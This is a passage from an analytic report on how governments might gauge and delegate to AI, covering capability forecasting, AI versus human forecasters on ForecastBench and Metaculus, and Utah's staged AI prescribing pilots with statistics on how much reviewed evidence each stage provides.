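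An error of two percentage points that is small for comparing models can be large for planning. In the 50-step example, a model with 97 percent accuracy per step gets the full answer right 22 percent of the time, while one with 99 percent accuracy does so 60.5 percent of the time. A forecaster whose estimate of per-step accuracy is off by two points could not tell the ministry which of these results to expect.

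These methods also work best when little changes except the amount of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes predictions of task performance as reliable in controlled settings but much noisier than predictions of loss. Models trained with similar computing power can differ widely because developers train them further after the first stage, drawing out latent abilities. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from this later training, so a forecast based on the first stage misses a large part of what the ministry would be buying.

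Developers are therefore getting better at predicting scores on familiar tests for models built in a familiar way. They have made much less progress in predicting the effects of a new training method or abilities that no earlier model had.

### Abilities that users find after release

A finished model can also have abilities its developer doesn't know about. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, is an early example. It improved results on mathematical word problems without further training. Wei and colleagues found that it beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so a researcher who tried it on a small model would have had good reason to abandon it.

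Users learn as well. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that experienced users of its Claude models attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful answers. Part of the difference may be selection, since people who get poor results tend to stop using a product. But if practice explains some of it, a ministry that tests a model in the first week will underestimate what its staff could do with the same model a year later.

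This gap is unlikely to close, because nobody can test a model with tools and methods that don't exist yet. The ministry can limit the damage by retesting models it already owns, instead of testing only when it buys a new one.

### Uneven ability

Ability also varies from task to task in ways that are hard to predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four close variants of one task.

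The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often each model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. The average for the same five models fell to 86 percent. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Asking the same model again would not reveal those errors. Asking a different company's model may not help much either, because the models tended to fail the same questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The ministry has good reasons to use two suppliers, but it should not assume that an answer is right because both suppliers' models agree.

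A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. This gives some support to the assumption behind the 50-step table, that errors on different steps are independent. It also means officials can't clear a model for a type of work by testing it on one example.

Among the original questions, people were most accurate on those that test vision and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, while the models showed the reverse. Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. Giving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its consistency score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision. An official who judged difficulty by personal experience might check the software's arithmetic but trust its reading of a figure from a scanned chart, where an error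 is more likely.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had failed. It also can't show that models are less consistent than people, because the human volunteers tried each original question only once. They correctly answered 91 percent of the original questions that were kept in the final exam.

Newer models are closing the gap between getting an answer right once and getting it right every time, at least on these simple questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 percent on the sixteen-answer measure, and Fable 5.2 scored 74 percent. Progress may be slower on longer work. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, improved more slowly in consistency than in accuracy.

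### Tests and paid work

In late 2025 the best models could solve 40 percent of FrontierMath problems but could complete almost no freelance projects to a professional standard. The freelance result comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed with Scale Labs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026), the index contains 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth a combined $144,000. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count the projects on which the AI did at least as well.

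The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports 4.17 percent for the previous leader and 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, so the best models can probably complete more of these projects now.

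One way to understand this rise is to suppose, as in the earlier example, that every project took 50 independent steps. The three results would then correspond to accuracies of 92.9, 93.8 and 96.4 percent per step. Real projects are not so uniform, but a gain of about three and a half percentage points per step could be enough to raise AI's success rate from one project in forty to nearly one in six. A planner who saw only the first two results could easily have concluded that freelance work was safe from AI for years.

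The Center for AI Safety tested the newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a project. Some of the gain may therefore come from the scaffolding rather than from training, and a forecast of the models' loss would not have included that part.

The gap between tests and paid work is closing quickly for projects of this kind, although Fable 5 still fell short on about five in six of them. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. But they note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. A ministry analyst, unlike a freelancer with a brief, may have to find out what the minister wants to know and persuade another department to release the figures.

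The ministry could build its own small index from last year's assignments. It would give the software the same material the analysts started with, including vague requests and incomplete data, and ask senior staff to compare the results without knowing who or what produced them. Repeating this each year before setting the training intake would give officials evidence about the ministry's own work, which a developer's scaling law can't provide.

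## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

Anyone can judge a probability forecast later by seeing whether the event happened, while most of the ministry's analysis needs a senior colleague to judge it. Since 2024, researchers have used such forecasts to compare AI systems with the best human forecasters. Few other kinds of analysis offer such a clear record of software catching up with experts. A team of professional forecasters was far ahead of a team of AI systems in mid-2025, but the two teams were almost level by summer 2026.

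### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that doesn't counts as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a borrower an 80 percent chance of missing a loan payment:

- If the borrower misses it, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If the borrower pays, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

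Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone with perfect foresight scores 0. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score: one who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect an average of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by claiming 90 percent.

A Brier score means little on its own, because anyone can do well on easy questions. To find out whether AI forecasts better than people, researchers have to give both the same questions or correct for the difference in difficulty.

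### Two contests

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, runs a contest called ForecastBench. Every two weeks it asks AI models 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so they cannot have memorised the answers. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from published statistics. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give the example of whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year's time. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

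ForecastBench compares AI models with 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer models have answered entirely different questions, so the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty, penalizing a bad forecast less on a hard question than on an easy one. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The general public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd over the previous year.

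Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest called FutureEval, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots, each an AI model with software for researching questions and submitting forecasts. The bots faced 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answered 99 of those questions.

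Metaculus formed the bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so that a bot could not get onto the team through a lucky run on the questions used for the comparison. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said.

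Metaculus compares the teams on a yes-or-no question by calculating 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to what actually happened. The bots score zero if the two probabilities are equal, and about −20 if the bots gave the outcome 57 percent and the professionals gave it 70 percent.

### How the gap closed

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series up to the latest tournament.

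| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is an approximation calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports, which means that two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart about 94 percent of the time. The samples are small, with 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025 and 99 in spring 2026.

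The first four tournaments gave no sign that bots would nearly catch up with professional forecasters. The bots' scores got worse between late 2024 and mid-2025, although the intervals are so wide that their true level could have been −15 throughout. Metaculus ran its next comparison with professionals in spring 2026, and by then the gap had almost vanished. The series therefore has no data from the period when most of the change took place.

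Better models probably explain part of the bots' improvement, and better scaffolding another part. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that ran one prompt on OpenAI's o3 model came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best such bot came 18th, behind systems that searched repeatedly, ran several models and combined their answers. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten, so improving the scaffolding doesn't require a large budget.

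Individually, the professionals still did better than the bots, though by less each time. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring 2026, but only four did in summer, when professionals took six of the top ten places. Combining bots helped only when the bots were good. In summer, the team of ten bots almost tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A ministry that bought several forecasting systems would do better to test them and combine the best few than to average them all.

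The change was also slow to be reported. The last spring questions resolved in May, but Metaculus did not publish its analysis until 2 September. In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* still cited an earlier statement by Metaculus that its professionals had led every contest "by a large margin". Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, had read the published record correctly, but that record was a year old.

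The ministry's proposed signpost was the first year in which software forecasts revenue more accurately than its best team. The FutureEval series suggests that this signpost could come too late. A yearly comparison on about a hundred questions can go from a clear human lead to a near tie from one year to the next, and an analyst takes six years to train. A safer signpost would be the first year in which officials can no longer show that their analysts are more accurate than the software.

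### The forecast of parity

ForecastBench showed a similar result, with steadier progress. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best AI systems were 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters. The best score had improved by 0.015 points over the previous year, so the gap equaled a little more than a year of progress. They extended the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They expected parity in June for dataset questions alone and in August for market questions.

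In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI had matched them on dataset questions in May, and a system from the company Cassi AI had now become the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. The central estimates were therefore one month too late for each type of question and four months too late overall. Those errors are small for a forecast about AI, although the interval was 22 months wide and so was likely to include the actual date.

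The trend was easier to extend here than in FutureEval because ForecastBench scores many models on hundreds of questions in each round, which averages out much of the luck. Even so, informed people had disagreed widely about when AI would match the best forecasters. Bastani and his co-authors had opened their October 2025 post with guesses of ten to fifteen years by the statistician Nate Silver and one to two years by the economist Tyler Cowen, who turned out to be right on this benchmark.

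"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are also consistent with a small human lead.

### Objections to the parity result

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the human scores date from July 2024, and the AI systems have improved since then. The scores also come from individuals who worked largely alone and forecast once, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair, and the institute warns that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

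FutureEval largely meets this complaint. Its professionals are current, they can discuss each question, and the bots have come within about a point of them twice. But the professionals have three days per question, so the contest doesn't test a human team that keeps revising its forecast over months. Good Judgment describes a test that comes closer to this, in which the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market, and Good Judgment says the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. This is some evidence of a human lead, but it covers a single subject with about eight decisions a year, and the newspaper ran the AI on past decisions, though it took precautions against the AI already knowing the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute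 planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and had apparently not published any results by early December. Good Judgment expects little from the round if it repeats the old format.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. A sports database provides much of the information needed to answer some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters surveyed by the institute expected AI to pass the benchmark early and thought that this would prove little, because AI has an advantage on weather, sport and finance.

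This objection narrows the result but doesn't overturn it. In FutureEval's spring tournament, the bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, but the pattern is consistent with AI gaining most where there are figures to look up. A finance ministry asks many questions of that kind. For example, forecasting next quarter's sales tax revenue is much more like answering a dataset question than predicting a coup.

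Looking things up and exercising judgement may also be less distinct than they seem. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long. An AI system can do that analysis. For one question, an agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's documents. De Neufville is a skilled forecaster who a year earlier had thought AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he works with Preseen, the company that built this agent.

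The most technical objection is that a model can do well on ForecastBench by repeating market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows participants the market's probability as it stood ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5 came close to copying these probabilities, as its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, therefore calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged. ForecastBench now uses an index on which answering 50 percent to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

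| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few entries will look good by luck. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did significantly better than the price. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair for those two because others had singled them out before the analysis.

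The superforecasters also saw the market price, so any objection to AI on this ground applies equally to them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their lead over the market price rests on only 57 resolved questions. The table does show that a market price, where one exists, is a better guide than most forecasting systems, and it is free to look up. But most of the ministry's questions would be about things nobody trades on, such as whether a particular port authority will repay its loan. Without a price, the test models scored 51.5, close to what guessing would score, but they also had no access to news. Their score is therefore a poor guide to how a full forecasting system would do on the port question.

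Some evidence points the other way. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports meeting a founder who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and he believes the claim. Writers hear such stories from winners and not from losers, so the stories are weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. They are also compatible with Dominus's result, because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while a forecaster on ForecastBench has to answer nearly every question.

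The critics are right that parity falls short of analytic superiority, which AI has not yet shown in a controlled comparison of forecasters. The institute thinks its results fit parity better than an AI lead, and the professionals were nominally ahead in both of FutureEval's 2026 tournaments. AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville, who reports those standings, compares the Cup to an exhibition match. When many bots enter, one may finish first by luck. FutureEval avoids this problem by choosing its bot team on separate questions.

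### What a buyer of forecasts can do at parity

If AI and human forecasters are equally accurate, the buyer should compare cost and speed, and AI is much cheaper and faster. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville estimates that an AI model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. The makers of the fifteen best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question.

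If the ministry wanted four forecasts a month about each of 40 public loans, it would need 1,920 a year. At $1.40 each, they would cost about $2,700. A commercial supplier would charge more, but even at fifty times that price the bill would be under $140,000. Human teams would cost $3.84 million at $2,000 per question, so in practice the ministry would ask them about a few loans once a year. AI that only matched the human teams' accuracy would still let officials ask about every loan, ask again each month, and follow up with questions about what would change the answer, though no single forecast would be better. De Neufville thinks decision makers have missed these follow-up questions most, since they can rarely tell what to do from a probability alone.

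Before relying on the software, officials should run it in parallel with their own analysts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems. It is a useful model for publishing reasons along with numbers. It would be unfair as a contest, because one AI system made its forecasts on 16 June and the experts could answer until 27 July, by which time they knew more. The ministry should give the software and the analysts the same question and deadline, and keep each from seeing the other's answer.

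An office comparing AI and human forecasters would also need enough questions to detect a difference between them. If its results varied as much from question to question as those in FutureEval's spring tournament, about 30 questions would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point gap. With the larger variation of a year earlier, it would need about 140. Detecting a two-point gap would take at least 650. Most offices will therefore find out fairly soon if one side is much worse, but they may never find out which is slightly better, and can then choose based on cost.

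Another reason to keep both for a while is that averaging their forecasts can improve accuracy. Suppose the software gives an event 80 percent, an analyst gives it 60 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The midpoint forecast, 70 percent, would have scored 0.09. The midpoint always scores at least as well as the average of the two scores, and the gain is the square of half the disagreement. If two equally accurate forecasters typically differ by 20 points, combining them improves the score by 0.01, half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. If they usually agree, the ministry gains almost nothing by paying for both.

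Once the ministry has some trust in the software, a small human team could keep answering a random sample of the questions, as Metaculus's professionals do with about a third. Without that team, the ministry would, like ForecastBench, end up comparing each new system with how well people forecast years earlier. It would also have no independent check if a supplier changed its model and the forecasts got worse.

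The analysts should keep leading the forecasting on some questions, because nobody has shown that AI's accuracy extends to those questions. For a government, the most important of these are conditional questions, which ask what will happen if it adopts a policy, such as how much fuel duty will bring in next year if the rate goes up. About a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted think it has improved but is still behind the best superforecasters. They expect results from a new test within a few months.

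Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a minister. Governments tend to raise taxes when money is short, often in a recession, so revenue may be low in the years after a rise even though the rise brought money in. The minister wants to know the effect of the rise, but the historical record covers only what happened after the government's actual choice, not what would have happened otherwise. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, play on many times and see what difference it made. AI may eventually have an advantage here, since it can work through a thousand combinations of circumstances, more than any human panel would sit through, but Alexander knows of no study of how well that works.

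AI forecasters are also untested over long horizons. The questions in FutureEval's spring tournament resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment points out that most of the questions ForecastBench had resolved were short-term. Human forecasters have no scored record over decades either, so nobody has shown that they forecast better than AI over such periods. The ministry would still keep analysts on its forty-year railway judgement to check the reasoning.

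## Handing over medical decisions in stages: the Utah prescribing pilot

Running AI alongside human experts produces a record of its performance, but someone has to decide how good that record must be before the AI may act alone. Utah has set numerical thresholds for this in medicine. The state lets AI handle some prescription renewals and, since October 2026, start patients on acne treatments, and it relaxes human review in stages as results come in. The plan relies on a few hundred reviewed cases rather than a forecast of how good medical AI will become, but those cases are weaker evidence than one might expect.

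### How well AI diagnoses simulated patients

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents some of the strongest evidence that AI can do a doctor's analytic work. It accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system in which a panel of AI "doctors" proposes diagnoses, debates them, and weighs what each further test would reveal against its price. In a simulation, the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

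In an earlier version of the study, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported a success rate of up to 85 percent, more than four times the physicians' rate. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, fairly objected that the 21 physicians, unlike real doctors, had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The new study partly answers this objection by allowing textbooks and web searches. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, physicians without references scored 22 percent, so the references added 14 points but still left physicians 47 points behind the AI.

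The comparison does not establish analytic superiority, because generalists are not a hospital's best experts on its hardest cases, which would normally go to specialists or a team. This objection is weaker for the emergency result, since generalists see many emergency patients.

Simulated cases also leave out most of what makes a wrong answer harmful. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. The hard cases come from a journal and all involve something unusual, which most people in a waiting room don't have. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and a system detects it 83 percent of the time but also wrongly suspects it in 2 percent of everyone else (an invented figure). Among 100,000 patients, it would find 83 real cases and raise 1,998 false alarms,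 or about 24 for each real case. A test made only of hard cases can't measure how often the system would raise such false alarms. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide more evidence.

### What Utah permits

Utah went ahead without such a study, but with much easier medical decisions. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend or adjust a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the limits on these agreements. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign. An agreement lasts up to twelve months, and the office may extend it twice, by a year each time, or end it at any time for any reason. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue. The office's *Agreement Between the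 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), signed with the start-up Nolla Health, forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026. An adult in Utah fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within about fifteen minutes the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It may choose only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Fixed rules, which the office calls hard stops, block or escalate the case of anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

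ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | Human review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No stated limit | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | None stated |

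To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. If a severe event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours. The software then loses its autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

The pilot follows a monitor-and-adapt approach, with the signposts written into a contract. If the software turns out worse than its makers expect, it stays in stage 1 and little is lost, but if it turns out better, it could reach stage 3 after twelve weeks, with most of the year left.

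### The earlier pilot and the medical board

Utah first tried a similar scheme on renewals, which are easier because a doctor has already chosen the drug. In 2025, the company Doctronic agreed to a pilot in which its AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 191 drugs, including treatments for high cholesterol and high blood pressure (HLTH, *Utah Tests AI For Routine Medication Refills Through Regulatory Relief Program*, 2026). Doctronic told the Deseret News (2026) that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time.

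About three months after the pilot began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the danger to the patient as minor-to-moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit were due in later phases. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so these results can't show how the AI would perform alone.

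In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They worried that the AI would come to authorise renewals without the clinical oversight patients need. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) states that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the normal standard of care.

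That reply justifies letting the first phase continue, but it doesn't settle the board's worry about what happens once physicians no longer approve each renewal in advance. The office has since met regularly with a working group from the board and shown it new proposals, and board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

The office has also tightened the renewal pilot. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total to move to the second phase, but now it needs 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, the company could have qualified almost entirely on common blood-pressure pills and then sent renewals of heart-rhythm drugs to pharmacies before a physician had checked them. AI ability varies from task to task, so a good record on one drug is weak evidence about another. The office also removed one heart-rhythm drug, flecainide, from the list.

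### What the stages can prove

Suppose physicians review n prescriptions and find no errors. If the software's true error rate is p, and errors are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The largest error rate still compatible with the run, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95 percent confidence, 100 error-free cases rule out error rates above about 3 percent, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6 percent.

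The last column below gives the chance that a harm striking one patient in 1,000 would not appear even once.

| Clean cases | Error rates ruled out | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, stage 1) | Above 3% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic, one medication group) | Above 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla, stage 2) | Above 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 5% |

If Nolla's software carried a risk that would harm 100 of its first 100,000 patients, there would still be a 61 percent chance of seeing no such harm in 500 cases. That chance is tolerable for acne creams, because serious harm from them is rare and patients can stop using them, but accepting it for a blood thinner would be reckless. The office seems to agree, since it requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

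Nolla's actual test is looser than one that allows no disagreements. It requires 95 percent agreement, so physicians can disagree with the software on up to five of the first 100 prescriptions. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 10 percent would have about a one-in-17 chance of passing. Many disagreements will be trivial, such as a preference for one cream over another, but 95 percent agreement isn't enough by itself to show that errors are below 3 percent.

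The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, 100 cases with no reported errors rule out error rates above 6 percent instead of 3. Two physicians reviewing independently should miss fewer errors than one, but a plausible proposal from the software can mislead them both. In the renewal pilots, the physicians whose names go on the prescriptions work for the companies, which have an incentive to see them agree with the software because agreement lets the companies advance to the next stage. Checks on that incentive are necessary, and the office says it verifies the key figures and has outside auditors review the acne pilot's decision logs.

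Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before treating live patients (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If none of those cases had produced an error, that would rule out error rates above 0.03 percent. But Fadul gave no error count, and past cases can't show what happens when a real patient uploads blurred photographs or forgets to mention a pregnancy.

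All of this evidence concerns one version of the software and one kind of patient. If Nolla replaced its model in month six, the 500 reviewed cases would be evidence about a product it no longer used. Fadul wants to extend the service to patients as young as 13, but no cases from that group have been reviewed. An institution copying Utah should specify in the contract which changes restart the count of reviewed cases. A supplier will resist restarting it for every minor update, so a sensible compromise is to run each new version on a stored set of old cases and return to full review only if its answers change noticeably.

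In the third stage, evidence accumulates slowly. With a 10 percent sample, physicians review only 3,000 of every 30,000 prescriptions. If five prescriptions in a month are dangerous, the sample has a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. Physicians also look at every reported side effect, so they should hear about painful rashes. They are much less likely to hear about a skin cancer that the software misclassified as acne, because the patient has no reason to complain until much later.

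### When agreement is the wrong test

Measuring AI by its agreement with physicians works only while physicians are nearly always right. On Microsoft's hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time and physicians 36 percent, so their answers must have differed in at least 47 percent of cases. Even on the emergency cases, they must have differed in at least 33 percent. A system that much more accurate than physicians would disagree with them too often to pass Utah's 95 percent test.

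Mild acne doesn't raise this problem because doctors treat it well. To delegate harder diagnoses, a regulator would need another standard, such as a biopsy result, how the patient fared over the next six months, or the judgment of specialists who don't know which answer came from the software. The imaginary finance ministry would face the same choice. It could score revenue forecasts against actual revenue, which would allow the software to score better than its analysts. But if it judged loan assessments by whether senior officials agreed with them, it would reject the software's improvements along with its mistakes.

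Two physicians review each case in Nolla's first stage, so the state could also measure how often they agree with each other and compare the AI against that rate. If the AI agrees with the physicians on 95 prescriptions out of 100, that would be close to their own rate if they agree with each other on 96, but would look worse if they agree on 99.

### Weighing AI advice or deferring to it

Once the software has a good record, a doctor who disagrees with it has to decide how much her own opinion should count. Philosophers who study expertise have two main answers. According to preemptionism, the judgement of a proven authority replaces your own reasons, because you are less reliable than the authority and mixing in your own view makes you wrong more often. According to the total evidence view, the authority's judgement is one strong reason to add to your others.

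Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the AI is right for 90 patients in 100, the doctor is right for 70, and their errors are independent.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

When the doctor and the AI agree, they are right for 63 patients out of 66, or 95 percent. When they disagree, the AI is right for 27 out of 34, or 79 percent. If the doctor must choose at once, she should go with the AI's answer in both cases, as preemptionism implies. But if she discarded her own opinion, she would be 90 percent confident about every patient. If she kept it, she would know that about a fifth of the AI's answers are wrong when they disagree, and could order another test in those cases.

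The usual objections to preemptionism are that people defer uncritically and that an authority nobody questions becomes entrenched. Both objections are stronger when the authority is an AI, because its reasoning is often opaque and it may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Someone who has stopped thinking about the case is therefore unlikely to notice a mistake. The total evidence view also has a drawback, since it requires the doctor to form an opinion on every patient, which is the work Utah hopes to save.

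Some philosophers deny that accuracy makes an AI an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), an article in *Minds and Machines*, argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack however accurate their predictions. On this account, a person who uses the system well can form a hybrid expert with it, and others should trust that pair. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI can be a source of authority and trust even if we haven't established that it is an expert.

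For an acne cream, the second position seems more accurate. A patient has good reason to follow advice that is right 99 times in 100, whether or not the adviser understands skin. Understanding matters more in cases unlike those in the record, where past accuracy is weak evidence, but Utah's hard stops send many of those to a physician. The hybrid account fits the first stage well, when physicians and software produce each prescription together, but it fits the third badly, because nine in ten prescriptions may involve no physician.

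Utah's stages therefore move from one view to the other. In stage 1, physicians weigh the AI's proposal with everything else they know and make the final decision. In stage 2, the AI's decision takes effect, and a physician can only correct it afterwards. By stage 3, the AI's judgement has replaced the physician's for most patients. The state has a reasonable answer to the charge of blind deference, since the software must perform well enough to advance to each stage and can be moved back. But that answer depends on the remaining reviewers being able to tell when the software has gone wrong.

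### Whether reviewers keep the skill to review

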